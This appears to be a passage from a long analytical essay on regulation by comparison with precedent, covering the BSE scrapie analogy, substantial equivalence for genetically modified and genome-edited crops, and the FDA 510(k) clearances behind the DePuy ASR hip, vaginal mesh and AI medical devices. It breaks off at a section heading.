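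The inquiry criticised the Working Party mainly over its treatment of animals that were infected but not yet ill. The members thought it worth removing the risk from sick cattle for everyone and the risk from offal for babies, but they did not explain why adults should go on eating the brains of cattle that might be incubating the disease. This criticism is convincing because it does not depend on hindsight. The Working Party had itself warned that an error would be extremely serious, which was reason enough for a cheap precaution, and the government adopted one within months.

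In early 1989, the comparison with scrapie was a fair working hypothesis but a weak basis for telling people that beef was safe. After a cat was diagnosed with a spongiform encephalopathy in May 1990, even the hypothesis was hard to defend, and the government should have asked its advisers to reconsider the conclusion from the beginning.

The origin of BSE is still uncertain. The Independent's *Inquiry rejects outright belief that disease is 'sheep scrapie in cattle'* quotes Lord Phillips, at the launch of his inquiry's report, calling it "a new, and more potent disease than scrapie". The inquiry thought it had probably begun with a prion mutation in cattle, or possibly sheep, in the early 1970s. The government responded by commissioning an independent review of the origin (Hansard, 2000), and in 2001 the reviewers judged that scrapie could still have been the source.

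## Genetically modified food and substantial equivalence

While British ministers were still relying on the comparison of BSE with scrapie, food regulators in other countries decided to compare crops into which scientists had inserted genes from other organisms with the ordinary crops that people already ate. They would judge a genetically modified tomato, for example, against ordinary tomatoes. When the two match closely enough, regulators call them substantially equivalent, a phrase that medical device regulators use for a different test. People have now eaten genetically modified food for about thirty years, and nobody has shown that a product on the market harmed their health. The comparison has worked so far, although it was usually combined with further tests, and the health data could not reveal every kind of harm.

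### How conventional crops became the reference

In May 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained in its *Statement of Policy* how it would apply existing food law to genetically modified crops. The agency would look at the characteristics of the food rather than the method of producing it, as it did for crops from traditional breeding. Producers had a legal duty to sell safe food, and the agency could take action against them if they did not. It would require advance approval only when a modification added a substance different enough from those already in food to raise safety questions. It expected most added substances to be proteins, fats and carbohydrates much like those people already ate. According to the FDA's *New Plant Variety Regulatory Information*, the agency set up a procedure in 1996 for developers to consult it before selling a new crop, but consultation is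 voluntary.

The FDA saw genetic engineering as the latest in a series of techniques for modifying crops. Breeders already crossed crops with distant wild relatives and used radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations. They then grew the resulting plants for years and discarded those with undesirable traits. The agency estimated that a new variety went through 10 to 100 site-years of trials, meaning the number of test sites multiplied by the number of years. These trials would reveal poor growth or a bitter taste, but not slow harm to the people who ate the plant.

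The general rule came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its 1993 report *Safety Evaluation of Foods Derived by Modern Biotechnology*, written by a group of national experts, said that the most practical way to judge a new food was to consider whether it was substantially equivalent to a conventional one. If it was, regulators could treat it "in the same manner with respect to safety" as the conventional food. If equivalence was hard to establish, they should concentrate on the differences between the two.

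The group gave the example of a potato modified with the gene for a protein in the outer coat of a potato virus. Viruses often infect potatoes, so people have long eaten such proteins, and nobody has linked the proteins to poisoning. The group would consider the modified potato equivalent to an infected one if the protein occurs in roughly the same amounts and in the part that people eat. An assessor should also check that the modification has not affected the potato's natural toxins or nutrients.

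A precedent might not apply if people prepare the new food differently. Cowpeas contain a protein that interferes with digestion, but proper cooking makes it harmless. If a scientist transfers the gene for this protein to a plant that people eat raw, centuries of eating cooked cowpeas provide little evidence about the new food's safety. The European railway rules address the same problem by requiring the new and existing systems to operate under similar conditions.

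Conventional foods, the basis for comparison, had never gone through much formal testing. The OECD group acknowledged that there was little record of how earlier generations had kept food plants safe, and that new varieties had generally not been assessed systematically. Some accepted foods are also dangerous if they are not prepared properly. Cassava root, for example, is quite toxic until processed. A finding that a new crop is as safe as a conventional one therefore means that it is as safe as food that people have learned, over a long time, to select and prepare.

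### What developers compare

A developer typically grows the modified crop beside its unmodified parent at several sites and measures the nutrients and known toxins in both, such as alkaloids in potatoes or psoralens in celery. Assessors also compare how the plants look and grow, according to *Evaluating Substantial Equivalence* (2002), from Austria's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt. The review *Safety evaluation of genetically modified foods* distinguishes crops with the same composition as the parent from crops that match it except for one well-defined trait. For the second kind, which includes most modified crops on the market, assessors examine the trait separately. If it is a new protein, they check whether it could be toxic or cause allergies.

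Natural variation makes the measurements harder to interpret. The OECD group pointed out that the vitamin C in a tomato rises and then falls as the fruit ripens, and also depends on its position on the vine and whether the plant grew in a field or a glasshouse. A modified tomato can therefore differ from its parent and still fall within the normal range for tomatoes. That is reassuring if the whole range is safe, but a wide range also makes a real change easier to miss.

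The more serious gap concerns toxins that nobody thinks to measure. The FDA described how one might arise. New DNA enters the chromosome at a more or less random place, where it can switch off one of the plant's own genes or change how active it is. In rare cases, this could restart a disused chemical pathway left over from the plant's evolution. The plant would then make a toxin not associated with its species, and a laboratory that tested only for the usual toxins would miss it.

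The agency considered this extremely unlikely in crops with a long history of use. It argued that the same kinds of genetic change happen during ordinary growth and breeding, and that in the few cases where a commercial variety had become unsafe, the toxin was already known from one of the parent species. This is better than reporting that nobody knows of any harm, because the agency described the failure mode and gave a reason to think it was no more common in the new crops than in the old ones. But that reason applies only to disturbances of the plant's own genes, so the developer has to investigate a protein from a bacterium or a distant species directly.

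### The soybean with a Brazil-nut protein

Soybeans contain little methionine, an amino acid that animals need, so farmers often add it to soy-based feed. In the early 1990s the American seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred tried to make this unnecessary by giving soybeans the Brazil nut gene for 2S albumin, a protein rich in methionine. Some people have severe allergic reactions to Brazil nuts, but researchers had not established which of the nut's proteins caused them.

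Nordlee, Taylor and colleagues (1996), in *Identification of a Brazil-Nut Allergen in Transgenic Soybeans*, tested the new beans on people with this allergy and on samples of their blood. An allergic person's blood contains antibodies that attach to the allergen. The researchers ran three tests:

1. They mixed an extract of the modified soybeans with pooled blood serum from four allergic people. The extract took up antibodies that would otherwise have attached to Brazil-nut proteins.
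2. They separated the proteins and exposed them to serum from nine people. Antibodies from eight of the nine attached to the 2S albumin, whether it came from the nut or from the modified soybean.
3. They pricked the skin of three people with extracts. All three reacted to the Brazil nut and the modified soybean, and none reacted to ordinary soybean.

The company abandoned the soybean and never sold it. It had intended the beans for animal feed, but grain handlers would have struggled to keep them out of human food.

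Comparison with ordinary soybeans was useful because it directed attention to a single new protein. The comparison alone would not have revealed the danger, since a table of nutrients would have shown an improvement, more methionine. The researchers found the allergen because they knew that Brazil nuts cause allergies and could obtain blood from people allergic to them.

Nobody has had the chance to become allergic to a protein that people have never eaten, so assessors cannot test for an existing allergy. They have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether the protein resembles known allergens and how quickly digestive juices break it down. StarLink, a maize, contained an insecticidal protein from a bacterium that was slow to break down. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not rule out an allergy and in 1998 allowed the maize only as animal feed. Two years later it was found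 in taco shells. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tested blood from 17 people who had reported reactions and found no sign that they were allergic to the protein. The EPA had restricted the maize because of what it did not know, but the restriction failed because the supply chain did not keep feed and food apart.

### Whether equivalence replaced toxicology

In the *Nature* article *Beyond 'Substantial Equivalence'*, Millstone, Brunner and Mayer (1999) argued that the concept was unscientific because nobody had defined how different a modified food could be before it stopped being equivalent. They also objected that chemical similarity is poor evidence of safety, because scientists cannot reliably predict a food's biological effects from its chemical composition. In their view, regulators had adopted the concept to spare companies the toxicological tests that a new food additive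 has to pass.

Critics of substantial equivalence pointed to a soybean that Monsanto had modified to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. Farmers would spray the crop, and spraying was known to alter the chemistry of soybeans, but Monsanto had used unsprayed beans in its comparison. Scientists at Monsanto published an analysis of sprayed beans in the same year and reported that these too were equivalent to conventional ones. The objection was still valid because the first comparison had not covered the crop as people would eat it.

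The OECD's own text also justifies the complaint about the definition. In the potato example, the amounts of viral protein must not be "grossly different", but the group gave no number. The definition is also partly circular. The group counted a food as substantially equivalent when its new traits are well characterised and there is "reasonable certainty of no harm" compared with the conventional food, and then concluded that equivalent foods raise no additional safety concerns. An assessor who follows this wording has to decide that a food is safe before declaring it equivalent, so the declaration adds no evidence.

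Peter Kearns and Paul Mayers, who worked on the OECD's programme, replied in *Nature* that substantial equivalence was a tool for use in safety assessments and did not replace them. Other defenders described it as a way to sort new foods so that regulators could focus on those that raised real questions.

The critics' alternative was also difficult to put into practice. For an additive, toxicologists find the highest dose that does no harm to laboratory animals and usually set the acceptable daily intake for people at a hundredth of it. This works for a chemical that people eat in milligrams. But a rat cannot eat a hundred times a human portion of soybeans, and a rat that eats little else may fall ill from a poor diet. Millstone and colleagues accepted that their method would restrict modified foods to a small part of people's diets. It would similarly limit ordinary potatoes. The Codex Alimentarius,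 the collection of international food standards run by two United Nations agencies, therefore acknowledges that risk analysis needs to be modified for whole foods.

The critics nevertheless changed how equivalence is used. In 1993 the OECD group had allowed a finding of equivalence to establish that a food was safe. The later Codex guideline on modified plants, which FAO reproduces, calls the concept a key step but "not a safety assessment in itself". Assessors use the comparison to identify similarities and differences, and then investigate the differences, including unintended ones, so matching nutrient levels are not enough to complete the assessment.

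### The evidence on outcomes

*Genetically Engineered Crops*, a 2016 review by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, found no substantiated evidence that foods from the modified crops then on sale were less safe than conventional ones. Besides reviewing animal experiments, the committee compared trends in cancer, obesity, diabetes, kidney disease, coeliac disease, autism and food allergies in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten these foods since the mid-1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where people had eaten far less of them. It found no pattern suggesting that the crops were a cause.

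Farm animals provide much more data. Van Eenennaam and Young (2014), in *Prevalence and Impacts of Genetically Engineered Feedstuffs on Livestock Populations*, examined American records on more than 100 billion animals from before and after modified feed became common. Health and productivity did not get worse. Later experiments had similar results. Steinberg and colleagues (2019) fed rats a herbicide-tolerant maize as up to a third of their diet for up to two years and found no adverse effects.

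These studies would probably have revealed a food that poisoned people quickly or caused a large rise in a disease, but they are much less able to detect smaller effects. If modified food had caused one in a thousand of the about 1.7 million new cancers diagnosed in Americans in 2016, nobody could have picked out those 1,700 cases from the national figures. Doctors noticed variant CJD after a few cases because it was distinctive, but they would have no such clue if a food slightly raised the rate of a common illness.

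Each of the other sources also has limits. Most of the animals in the livestock records were chickens, which farmers slaughter at about six or seven weeks, so the records contain little information on diseases that develop slowly. An effect that occurs in one rat in a thousand has only about a one in twenty chance of appearing in a group of fifty. The comparison between continents is rough, because Americans and Europeans differ in many other ways, and Europeans eat meat from animals raised on modified soy. The National Academies committee itself warned that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect.

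The good record also comes mostly from maize, soybeans, cotton and oilseed rape modified to resist insects or tolerate a herbicide. People eat much of this harvest as oil or syrup, which contain almost no protein. The Brazil-nut soybean is not in the record because the company abandoned it. So thirty years of data support the whole procedure, in which developers compare, test the differences and drop some products, but do not show that comparison alone would have been enough.

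The record also covers only food safety. The OECD group excluded environmental safety from its report, and the National Academies committee found that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a major problem where farmers relied heavily on herbicide-tolerant crops.

### The EU law on new genomic techniques

Newer methods, chiefly genome editing, let scientists change a plant's DNA at a chosen place, often without adding a gene from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such plants fall under EU law on genetically modified organisms, which requires a risk assessment and authorisation. The European Commission proposed looser rules in July 2023. The European Parliament adopted the final version on 17 June 2026 by 431 votes to 201, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026). The new law came into force on 16 July 2026, but the old rules remain until it applies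 on 17 July 2028, as the European Commission explains. The Commission still has to decide what evidence developers must submit.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 plants count as equivalent to conventional ones and are exempt from the law on genetically modified organisms. All others are in category 2 and still need a risk assessment and authorisation. The legislators changed several of the category 1 criteria after the Commission's first draft, which *Genome-Editing Products Line up for the Market* reprints. In the table below, a nucleotide is a single letter of DNA.

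| Feature | Commission's draft, 2023 | Law, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Small replacements or insertions | Up to 20 nucleotides each | The same |
| Deletions | Any length | The same |
| Longer insertions | Targeted, from DNA that breeders can already use | From DNA that breeders can already use |
| Changes in one protein-coding sequence | No separate limit | At most three, for edits that use no donor DNA |
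| Total number of changes | 20 per plant | 20 per set of chromosomes |

A longer insertion must also leave the plant's own genes uninterrupted, unless the resulting combination of DNA already occurs in plants that breeders can use. A soybean with a Brazil-nut gene could not qualify, because breeders cannot cross the two species. The legislators also excluded plants whose intended traits include herbicide tolerance or production of a known insecticidal substance, however small the genetic change. They justified both exclusions by citing the risks of resistant weeds, heavier spraying and harm to pollinators. For every other trait, officials check only whether the plant meets the criteria, and the legislators state that this check involves no risk assessment.

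### The objections of ANSES

ANSES, the French agency for food and environmental safety, criticised the draft criteria in *Plants derived from new genomic techniques* (2023). It pointed out that the Commission had not defined a conventional plant, although this was the reference for the comparison. It also wanted the number of permitted changes to depend on the size of a plant's genome. The final law partly meets this request by tying the limit to the number of chromosome sets, so bread wheat, which has six sets, may have three times as many changes as maize, which has two.

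The agency's main objection, set out in ANSES's *Conclusions of the Biotechnology Working Group* (2024), was that the Commission had no scientific justification for assuming that plants with similar types, sizes and numbers of genetic changes would carry similar risks. A short insertion can do more harm than a long one, depending on what it does to the plant. The working group also thought that the Commission should have considered how likely a breeder was to produce the same combination of changes by conventional methods.

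Mullins, Bresson and colleagues (2024) replied for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in *Scientific opinion on the ANSES analysis of Annex I*. They calculated that a maize plant naturally acquires 20 to 30 new mutations per generation, and that the radiation or chemicals used in breeding cause 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. They therefore considered a limit of 20 conservative. The maize figure holds only at the top of the range of mutation rates they quote. At the bottom, a genome of roughly 2.3 billion nucleotides would acquire fewer than one mutation per generation. But their argument does not depend on the higher figure, because even the lowest rate, multiplied by 1,000, gives hundreds of mutations in plants that breeders may already sell without a risk assessment.

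On risk, Mullins and colleagues agreed that the size of a change does not determine its effect. They replied that the same is true of conventional plants, that the criteria are not meant to measure risk, and that EFSA's earlier work had found no additional hazards from the new techniques. GMWatch's *Pollinis slams EFSA opinion on French health agency's warnings* reports that Pollinis, a French campaign group, complained that EFSA had completely ignored ANSES's arguments. The complaint is unfair, because EFSA addressed the main points one by one and conceded that the term "targeted site" needed a clearer definition. But its answer on risk was short and relied mostly on its previous opinions.

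The strength of EFSA's position is that it holds new and old plants to the same standard, but twenty random mutations are not much like twenty chosen ones. Most random mutations fall where they make no difference to the plant, whereas developers choose edits for their effects. *The Potential of NGTs to Overcome Constraints in Plant Breeding*, published in November 2025 while the law was still under discussion, made the related criticism that a change's location in the genome matters at least as much as its type and size. Counting changes is a sound way to establish whether nature could have produced the plant, but it gives much less information about whether the plant is safe to eat.

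Suppose a developer deletes one gene from a potato so that it bruises less, and the deletion also raises the level of natural toxins in the tubers. A single deletion is well within the limits for category 1. Separate EU rules on novel foods would require a risk assessment if the potato's level of undesirable substances had changed significantly, but the criteria of equivalence do not require anyone to measure the toxins. A conventional breeder could produce the same potato by accident, but in practice breeders test potatoes for these toxins. The new law therefore relies on developers of edited plants to be as careful as breeders have been.

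Any harm from category 1 plants may be hard to trace. Their seed must carry a label and the plants will appear in a public database, but food made from them needs no special label in shops. A doctor treating an unusual case of food poisoning could ask what the patient had eaten, but the patient would not know whether the potatoes came from an edited variety.

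## Hip implants and surgical mesh cleared by resemblance to older devices

When the FDA finds a new medical device substantially equivalent to an older one, the manufacturer may start selling it, whereas food assessors must still investigate the differences after such a finding. Nearly all medical devices in the United States, including software that uses AI, reach the market through a finding of substantial equivalence, according to *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023).

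Serious recalls are rare among devices that the FDA clears by comparison with older ones, but two kinds of implant cleared this way injured many patients. About 13% of patients with the DePuy ASR, an all-metal artificial hip, needed another operation within five years. Vaginal mesh, a synthetic net that supports the pelvic organs, wore through the surrounding tissue in some women. The comparisons for both implants led back to products that manufacturers had already stopped selling.

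### How the 510(k) route works

The route takes its name from section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It works as follows:

1. The manufacturer chooses a predicate device, meaning a legally marketed device with which to compare the new one.
2. It sends the FDA a notification that compares the two. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Best Practices for Selecting Predicate Devices* puts the deadline at 90 days before the device goes on sale.
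3. The FDA checks that both devices have the same intended use.
4. It then compares their technology. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must supply data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate, and the differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.
5. If the FDA is satisfied, it clears the device, which can then serve as a predicate for others.

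The test in step 4 is narrower than it sounds. Surgeons ask how fast every artificial hip wears. The same question applies to a hip with a larger ball, so the manufacturer can truthfully say that the change raises no new question, even if the new hip wears faster. Whether anyone discovers the faster wear depends on what data the FDA requests, and it often accepts laboratory tests without a clinical trial.

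The oldest predicates never went through any review. Congress first gave the FDA general power to review devices before sale in the Medical Device Amendments of 28 May 1976. The law let products already on the market stay there, and manufacturers could use them as predicates. It also sorted devices into three classes by risk. Toothbrushes are in class I and infusion pumps are in class II. Class III is for high-risk devices and those the FDA has not yet classified.

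Congress meant class III devices to go through premarket approval, the only route that requires clinical data, but it let older types use the 510(k) route until the FDA had reviewed each one. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to set a timetable for finishing these reviews. In December 2012, 19 types of class III device, including metal-on-metal hips, could still use the 510(k) route (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013, *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*).

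A device can serve as a predicate even after its manufacturer has recalled it, provided the FDA has not formally removed it from the market and no court has ruled against it. In 2012 Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, said the law required the centre to accept such predicates, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). A 510(k) clearance therefore means that a device is no less safe than its predicate, but it does not establish how safe the predicate was.

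### The ancestry of the ASR hip

In most artificial hips, a ball turns in a socket lined with plastic, but in the ASR both surfaces were a cobalt-chromium alloy. Designers of such hips hoped they would last longer, move more freely and dislocate less often. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, introduced the ASR in 2003 as a resurfacing implant, which caps the top of the patient's own thigh bone. It also made a version for total hip replacement, with a ball on a metal stem. The FDA cleared that version's cup and ball in August 2005.

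In its *510(k) Summary* (2005), DePuy named three predicates and cited similarities in "design, material composition, and intended use". It did not say which predicate supported which feature, but most of the matches are fairly clear from the descriptions. The last row of the table comes from the application for a later version, the ASR 300, as listed in Innolitics' *DEPUY ASR 300 ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM*.

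| Feature of the ASR | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Metal ball in a metal cup | DePuy Pinnacle and Wright Medical Transcend |
| Large ball | Transcend, in its larger sizes |
| Sleeve joining the ball to the stem | DePuy Ultima |
| Porous outer surface, into which bone can grow | Lunceford cup |

Ardaugh and colleagues point out that the bearing, the surface and the large ball each resembled a feature of an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three. They call this a "split predicate". The school in the earlier example could likewise show that its stage had the legs of one safe stage and the platform of another, without knowing whether those legs would hold that platform.

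The researchers traced the ASR's ancestry back more than five decades, through 95 devices, including 52 kinds of cup, to three metal hips from before 1976: the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Manufacturers had long since discontinued all three because their recipients needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other hips. So the first premise of the argument from precedent, that the reference is safe, was false at the start of the chain, and people who used hip implants already knew it.

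Ardaugh and colleagues date the clearance of the ASR XL to July 2008. The application, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEPUY ASR XL MODULAR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM*, shows that this clearance only added larger sizes to the 2005 system. DePuy wrote that the change was "simply" additional cup sizes and raised no new issues of safety or effectiveness. The FDA had cleared one of the application's seven predicates, the ASR 300, on 30 January 2008, 26 days before DePuy dated its summary on 25 February.

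### What the ASR did in patients

As the metal surfaces rubbed together, they shed tiny particles. Cobalt and chromium entered the blood, and tissue around the joint became inflamed. According to *Framing the failure of medical implants*, some patients had pain that nobody could at first explain, while blood tests showed that other patients' hips might be failing without any pain. *Living with a recalled implant* lists loosening and tumour-like masses of tissue among the reasons for repeat surgery, and reports that about 93,000 people received either version of the ASR.

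The size of the ball probably contributed. A study in *The Lancet*, reported by RAPS, found that the failure rate of metal-on-metal hips rose by 2% for each extra millimetre. On that trend, the 63-millimetre ball that the FDA cleared in 2008 would fail about 17% more often than the previous largest, which was 55 millimetres. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because the recall instructions in FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) call for extra care with small components when the surgeon had set the cup at a steep angle.

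National registries, which record hip operations and any later revision (surgery to replace or remove the implant), revealed the problem. In 2007 the Australian registry reported a high revision rate for an ASR implant, presumably the resurfacing version, and in September 2008 it reported one for the total hip. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the total hip's five-year revision rate at about 13%, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy had withdrawn the product in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled the ASR worldwide in August 2010.

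Ardaugh and colleagues think a clinical trial might have exposed the fault before the ASR went on sale, because its revision rate already stood out in the Australian registry after nine months. This depends on the size and length of the trial. At the five-year rates, a trial with 200 patients in each group would have had about 26 revisions with the ASR and 6 with other hips, a clear difference. At nine months there would have been far fewer revisions, and a trial of that size could easily have missed a difference that was detectable in a national registry.

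By July 2008 the FDA could have had reason to doubt the comparison even without a trial. It could have known that the oldest predicates had failed, that nobody had tested the combination of features in a clinical study for the agency, and that a registry abroad had reported trouble with a closely related implant. The procedure did not require anyone to consider these facts together. In 2016 the FDA required premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips, with applications due by 18 May, almost exactly forty years after the Medical Device Amendments. It has approved none since and says that manufacturers cannot currently sell them legally.

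### Vaginal mesh and the ProteGen sling

Surgeons insert transvaginal mesh to hold up pelvic organs that have slipped out of place (prolapse) or to support the urethra in women who leak urine. Carl Heneghan and colleagues at the University of Oxford traced 61 mesh devices back through their predicates to only two products, Ethicon's Mersilene mesh, which the FDA cleared in 1985, and Boston Scientific's ProteGen sling, cleared in 1996. They found no new clinical trial data for any of the 61 at the time of clearance. Evidence from randomised trials came an average of five years later, and in some cases as many as fourteen.

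Boston Scientific recalled the ProteGen in 1999 over safety concerns, according to Drugwatch's *Vaginal Mesh Devices Released Without Clinical Trials* (2017). The recall did not affect the legal status of devices the FDA had cleared by comparison with the ProteGen, and manufacturers could still cite those devices as predicates.

The ProteGen had itself reached the market by comparison with Mersilene. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* notes that Ethicon had developed Mersilene for hernias and that nobody had tested it in the pelvic floor. A hernia mesh usually lies in the abdominal wall, whereas a vaginal mesh lies under thinner tissue that bacteria colonise and has to move with the organs around it. The conditions of use had therefore changed, as they did between cooked cowpeas and a plant that people eat raw.

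The material also changed, from polyester in the ProteGen to mostly polypropylene in later meshes. Polypropylene tends to shrink after surgery, and a shrinking mesh can erode the tissue around it or perforate an organ. It is also hard to remove, because it is designed to let tissue grow into it. Heneghan's team thought the change in material alone should have ruled out a claim of equivalence, CTV News reports in *Inadequate surgical mesh regulation put women at risk*.

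In 1999 the FDA asked manufacturers of new mesh for its tensile strength and burst pressure, but not for tests of repeated stretching. Researchers then knew little about the mechanics of the pelvic floor, so nobody could say which properties a good mesh needed. Manufacturers could therefore show that a new mesh matched the old one on every measurement they submitted, without reporting the properties that later injured patients.

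In a trial of 389 women described in *Surgical Updates in the Treatment of Pelvic Organ Prolapse*, the repair was successful after one year in 61% of women who received mesh and 35% of women treated using only their own tissue. But the mesh group had more bleeding and more bladder injuries. A review of several trials, updated in 2016, found that women with mesh were 2.4 times as likely to need further surgery for any pelvic floor disorder, largely because 8% needed an operation for exposed mesh. Comparing a new mesh with an older one could not have revealed this trade-off between mesh and surgery without it, which a woman needs to know about when choosing treatment.

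In 2001 the FDA cleared the first mesh designed specifically for prolapse, and about 100 synthetic meshes followed, according to *The Role of Vaginal Mesh Procedures in Pelvic Organ Prolapse Surgery*. The FDA warned doctors about complications in 2008. In 2011 it reported that complications were more common than expected and that mesh did not improve quality of life more than conventional surgery. It moved mesh for prolapse into class III in 2016, and in 2019 it ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling mesh for vaginal repair of prolapse.

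### How small differences accumulate

Suppose that each new device carries 2% more risk than its predicate, and that the FDA accepts each one as equivalent. After twenty clearances, the newest device is about 49% riskier than the original (1.02^20 ≈ 1.486), although every comparison looked close. The 2% is illustrative. Nobody has measured such a figure, and some real devices are safer than their predicates.

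No practical trial could detect a single step of this size. If 3% of patients with the older hip need revision within five years, 3.06% would with the new one. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need well over a million patients in each group. UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) reports 327,000 total hip replacements a year in the United States, so recruitment would take nearly eight years even if every patient joined. A trial comparing the twentieth device directly with the first would need only a few thousand patients in each group, because the rates would be about 4.5% and 3%.

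The European railway rules guard against this kind of drift by counting small changes together. Under the 510(k) route, each cleared device can serve as the comparison for the next, and the manufacturer does not have to compare its product with the original.

A more plausible explanation for the ASR than drift of 2% per link is that its designers combined features that were each tolerable separately, and the risk rose sharply in one step. At 2% per link, it would take about 74 successive clearances to raise the revision rate from 3% to 13%. No single line is likely to have been that long, because the 95 devices in the ASR's ancestry included many parallel branches. Comparing a device directly with a distant ancestor would catch slow drift, but only a test of the finished device can reliably catch a harmful combination.

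### Devices whose predicates were recalled

Kadakia and colleagues studied what happens when manufacturers use recalled devices as predicates. They considered only Class I recalls, which the FDA uses when there is a high probability of serious harm or death. (Class I is the most serious class of recall but the least risky class of device.) They identified 156 devices that were cleared through the 510(k) route and subject to a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 devices whose predicates they could find, 56 (44%) had cited a predicate with a Class I recall.

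This percentage covers only devices that were eventually recalled, so it does not show that citing a recalled predicate is dangerous. The researchers therefore also compared devices that cited recalled predicates against matched controls. The devices with recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later (95% confidence interval, 3.59 to 11.40).

Even the lower end of that range is a large difference, but the study does not establish its cause. New devices may inherit faulty designs from their predicates, or imperfect matching could have left more inherently hazardous products, such as ventilators, in one group. The FDA replied, according to The Hill, that it acts against a device that relies on a recalled predicate if the manufacturer has not adequately fixed the root cause. That policy is sensible, but judging by these figures, it either misses many faults or applies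 to only a small share of the recalls.

The study also leaves out less serious categories of recall. The FDA's record for one size of the ASR XL lists "Device Design" as the cause and classifies the recall as Class II, so a count of Class I recalls would exclude it.

A second study from 2023, led by researchers at the University of Minnesota, covered more than 35,000 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. Devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls were about 81% more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none. Kadakia and colleagues found a much larger increase, but the two studies counted different things and cannot be compared directly.

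The Minnesota researchers also found more recalls among devices that cited several predicates or newer ones. Both findings fit the history of the ASR XL, which had seven predicates, one of them less than a month old. They also fit the general argument for relying on precedent, since an older predicate's faults have had more time to appear. But old products still in use may belong to safer and more settled types of technology, which could also explain why devices citing them are recalled less often.

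### Whether to replace the route

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, published a review, commissioned by the FDA, of the 510(k) route. The institute concluded that the route could not become a real test of safety and effectiveness as long as the standard was substantial equivalence to an older device. It found that clearance did not show whether a device was safe, though it did not claim that the devices on the market were generally unsafe. It recommended that the FDA design a new system instead of modifying the old one, but the FDA kept the route.

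Defenders of the route can point out that few cleared devices have a serious recall. Going by the two studies from 2023, about one device has a Class I recall for every seventy clearances. The Minnesota database contains about 2,200 clearances a year, and Kadakia and colleagues found about 31 devices a year with Class I recalls. The ratio is rough because the studies cover different periods, and the true rate of dangerous devices could be higher because a recall happens only after somebody notices a problem. Still, most cleared devices are modest variations on familiar products, for which comparison works well.

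They also argue that full trials for every device would delay useful ones. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre after the mesh study accepted that long trials are expensive and can cause such delays, but added that newer devices are not always better. Stricter review does not guarantee safety either. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the last decade had serious recalls. These products are riskier, so the figure does not show that approval is worse than clearance. Rita Redberg, one of the researchers who traced the ASR's ancestry, has noted that even premarket approval does not always involve a randomised trial.

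The Institute of Medicine was right about what clearance proves, but that does not justify requiring a clinical trial for every new thermometer. The case for clinical data is much stronger for permanent implants. A hospital can stop using a faulty thermometer the day it hears of a recall, but a patient with a faulty hip implant needs an operation. The full extent of the damage from the ASR also took years to appear, and by then tens of thousands of people had the implant.

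### The FDA's draft advice on choosing a predicate

In September 2023 the agency published a draft of *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023). Lockwood, in *FDA new guidance for predicate devices*, summarises its four recommendations. A manufacturer should prefer a predicate that

- went through clearance with well-established test methods,
- has performed at least as safely and as well as expected,
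- has no known safety problems of certain kinds linked to its design or use, and
- has had no recall because of its design.

The agency had earlier considered focusing on the age of predicates, but dropped the idea after public comments. According to RegDesk, the agency recognised that an old implant may have a long safety record and that new software may benefit from recent advances.

The advice would not bind manufacturers even in its final form, and in March 2026 the FDA's website still marked it "Not for implementation". *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* includes it on an "Under Construction" list of documents that the FDA intends to develop as resources permit but has not scheduled for publication that year. The same list includes planned guidance on the evidence the FDA expects for implants and on when a 510(k) application should include clinical data.

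The recommendations would have helped only partly with the ASR and vaginal mesh. DePuy had not yet recalled the ASR in early 2008, so the ASR XL would have passed the recall check. The Australian figures might still have counted against it under the performance recommendation. After 1999, a manufacturer following the advice would probably have avoided the ProteGen as a predicate. But it could still have chosen a later mesh that the FDA had cleared by comparison with the ProteGen, because the four recommendations apply to the predicate and not to its ancestors.

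## AI medical devices cleared by the same route

Most AI medical devices in the United States reached the market the same way the ASR hip and vaginal mesh did, by comparison with an older device. *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (Laurent, 2026) reports that the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries on 5 September 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) went through the 510(k) route, 21 had premarket approval, and 40 used the De Novo route, which is for devices that pose low to moderate risk and have no predicate. The FDA warns that the list is incomplete because the agency identifies devices by looking for AI terms in public summaries.

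According to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, about three quarters of the devices are for radiology. A typical program marks a suspicious spot on a scan or moves an urgent scan to the top of the radiologist's queue. It learns from labelled images, so two programs with the same stated purpose can differ greatly in accuracy. Resemblance to an older device is therefore weak evidence of how well a new one works, and patients depend mainly on the tests the FDA requires in addition to the comparison.

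### Breast software compared with fracture software

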